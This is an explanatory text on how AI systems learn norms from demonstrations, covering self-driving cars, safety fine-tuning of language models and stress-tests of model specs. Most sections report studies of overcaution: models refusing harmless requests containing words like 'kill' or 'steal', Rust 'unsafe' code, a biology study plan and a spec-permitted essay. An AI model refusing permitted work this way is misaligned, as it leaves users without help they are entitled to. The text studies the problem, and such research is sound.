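Chang and colleagues describe two cars that had to choose between rules on real roads. One was the Waymo car that swerved around a fallen scooter rider and nearly entered oncoming traffic. The other was a Tesla driving itself, which entered the oncoming lane to go around a large puddle.

Nearly any ranking of driving rules would favor the Waymo car's action, but the Tesla's is harder to defend. Chang and colleagues interpret it as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road, whereas their own default ranking puts comfort last. Going around the puddle may also have been a safety measure if the water was deep enough to affect steering, and the oncoming lane may have been clear.

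Neither case shows that learning from demonstrations succeeded or failed, because Chang and colleagues don't say whether either manoeuvre was learned or programmed. The footage can't show which, since a car with a programmed ranking, a car with a learned reward and a car that copies human drivers could all make the same swerve. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the software and its training data, or tests in which the scooter rider is missing, the oncoming lane is occupied, or the puddle is shallow.

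### Example answers as demonstrations

Language models generate answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often fine-tune a model, or train it further, on requests paired with example answers. This is behavioural cloning, where the state s is the request plus the answer so far, the action a is the next token, and training raises the sum of log π(a|s) over all the tokens in the example answers.

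The demonstrator may be a person or another model. Either way, the examples show how to reply to certain requests, but not always the reason for the reply. A refusal to explain how to break into a house could come from a rule against helping burglars, a rule against discussing houses, or a habit of refusing any request that contains the word "break".

The two norms that matter most here are that the model should help the user and that it should not help anyone cause harm. They conflict when an answer would have both legitimate and dangerous uses. "How can I kill weeds?" involves no conflict, but a model that has learned to refuse any request containing the word "kill" will refuse it anyway.

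### When examples of refusal cause false refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured this on an early generation of open models. They fine-tuned the models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe requests with safe answers, mostly refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples made the models' answers much less harmful, with no clear loss of general ability. With 2,000 examples, the main model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones.

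Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data lacked harmless requests with alarming words. Without such examples, a model that refuses any request containing the word "kill" fits the data as well as one that refuses requests with harmful intent. The recordings of drivers who stayed in lane on an empty road are ambiguous in the same way, because they fit both a rule to always stay in lane and a rule to stay in lane except in emergencies.

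The models also generalised too little across different wordings of the same request. Models trained on unsafe requests phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied with unsafe instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions.

Researchers in 2026 still use a similar training setup to study the problem. For example, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) fine-tunes models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 safety examples, then tests ways to reduce false refusals.

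In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) looked for the part of the example answers that causes false refusals. They fine-tuned four small open models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, each on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 unsafe requests paired with safe answers. They kept the requests the same and varied the safe answers, which gave a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" followed by a reason, only the refusal, or only the reason. The table shows how often the resulting versions of Llama-3.1-8B answered requests from two harmless and two harmful test sets.

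| Example answers | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reason | 39%, 41% | 2%, 2% |
| Refusal only | 48%, 44% | 3%, 2% |
| Reason only | 71%, 60% | 2%, 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80%, 72% | 4%, 5% |

Removing the stock refusal greatly reduced false refusals, and naming the act reduced them further. "Counterfeiting money is illegal" worked better than "This kind of behavior is illegal". The improvement came with a small loss of safety. In another model, Mistral-7B, compliance with one set of harmful requests was 0% with the method in the first row and 8% with the method in the last row.

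Another experiment gives more direct evidence of cause. Kim and Kim added the stock refusal to about 51 of the 256 answers that contained only reasons, choosing those whose requests contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" requests, down from 88%, while the share of "kill" requests it answered barely changed. When the word was "steal", the share of harmless "steal" requests it answered fell from 64% to 52%.

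The result for "money" is less clear. Adding refusals to the "money" examples lowered the answer rate for harmless "money" requests from 60% to 36%, but adding them to the examples for any of the other four words also lowered it to 42%. Most of the drop therefore did not depend on which word's examples included refusals.

The wording of the refusal is only part of the explanation. When Kim and Kim began the safety answers with "Thank you for asking!" and left out the refusal, the model answered 44% of one set of harmless requests and 46% of the other. Any fixed opening apparently makes the model more likely to match requests by their surface features. With 15 different refusals instead of one, the model answered 55% of each set, more than with one fixed refusal but less than with reasons alone.

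These results support teaching a learner what a rule is for. A reason that mentions counterfeiting identifies which feature of the request matters. But behavioural cloning only trains the model to write such reasons, and the experiments don't show that the reasons affect whether it helps.

### When two written principles conflict

Many developers also write down principles for their models, such as OpenAI's model spec and Anthropic's constitution. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested 12 leading models on requests in which two values conflict.

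They sampled 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three language models wrote requests that required a trade-off between the values in each pair, and also wrote versions in which the user clearly favored one side, since a neutral question is easy to answer evasively. This produced more than 410,000 requests. In one, a user asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs.

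Another model then rated each answer on both values, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favoring it. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the 12 ratings for each value and used the larger of the two as their measure of disagreement. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, at least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

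To find out whether disagreement pointed to problems in the written principles, they checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's model spec. Three models from different companies judged each answer, and the majority decided whether it complied. Answers the judges found ambiguous counted as failures.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five models complied | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
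| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Some of the requests on which all five failed involve norm conflicts. The spec requires models to assume the user has good intentions and also to restrict dangerous information. When a request has both a legitimate and a harmful use, helping can break the principle on dangerous information, and refusing can break the principle of assuming good intentions.

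However, a failure by all five models does not prove that every possible answer would break the spec. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Under the spec, models should present any point of view on request, and its example about a tobacco company suggests that they should have complied. The models may have refused because of a separate principle about factual accuracy, or because they had learned something other than the spec.

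The judges are also fallible. Any two agreed on roughly 70% of answers, and many disagreements came from reading the same principle differently. One request was for a school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while another rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate.

A spec may lack necessary detail even when every answer complies with it. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safe alternatives and others offered nothing, but the judges found that all the answers complied with the spec.

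### What can be traced to the examples

Bianchi and colleagues varied the number and phrasing of the safety examples, and Kim and Kim varied only the answers in them. Both kept the rest of the training the same, so differences between the models within each study come from the examples. This conclusion doesn't extend to the commercial models that Zhang and colleagues tested, because the companies also train those models by reinforcement learning. People or other models grade the answers, often against the written principles, and training makes highly graded answers more likely.

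Reinforcement learning could teach a model which principle should give way in a real conflict, which example answers don't, because a grader can compare a helpful answer with a cautious one. But *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict, the outcome depends on the people who rate answers and on the training algorithms. The model may then learn a priority that nobody at the company wrote down, or no consistent priority if graders disagree as often as the three judges did.

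Some refusals come from a separate filter rather than from the model's training. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request for a plan to study synthetic biology, which they attribute to a separate classifier that blocks biological risks. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on 141 biology prompts, counts a request as refused when the provider's filter blocks it. This makes sense for measuring what users experience, but it means a high refusal rate doesn't show that the model learned to refuse.

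Other false refusals have a less clear cause. Several models refused to write a short program using "unsafe" code, an ordinary feature of the Rust programming language. This looks like the reaction to alarming words that Kim and Kim produced with stock refusals. But the larger models refused while smaller ones complied, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that more safety training may be the reason. That training could include example answers, reinforcement learning or both.

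Researchers can test how a written priority affects a trained model without access to its training. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) gives a model a list of up to 26 clauses and reverses the one that ranks two values, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, while keeping the other clauses and the user's request the same. Varying the wording and order of the clauses helps rule out the possibility that the model is reacting to those features instead. If the answer changes with the priority, the model is responding to its current instructions. To learn what the example answers in its training contributed, researchers would have to change them and retrain the model.
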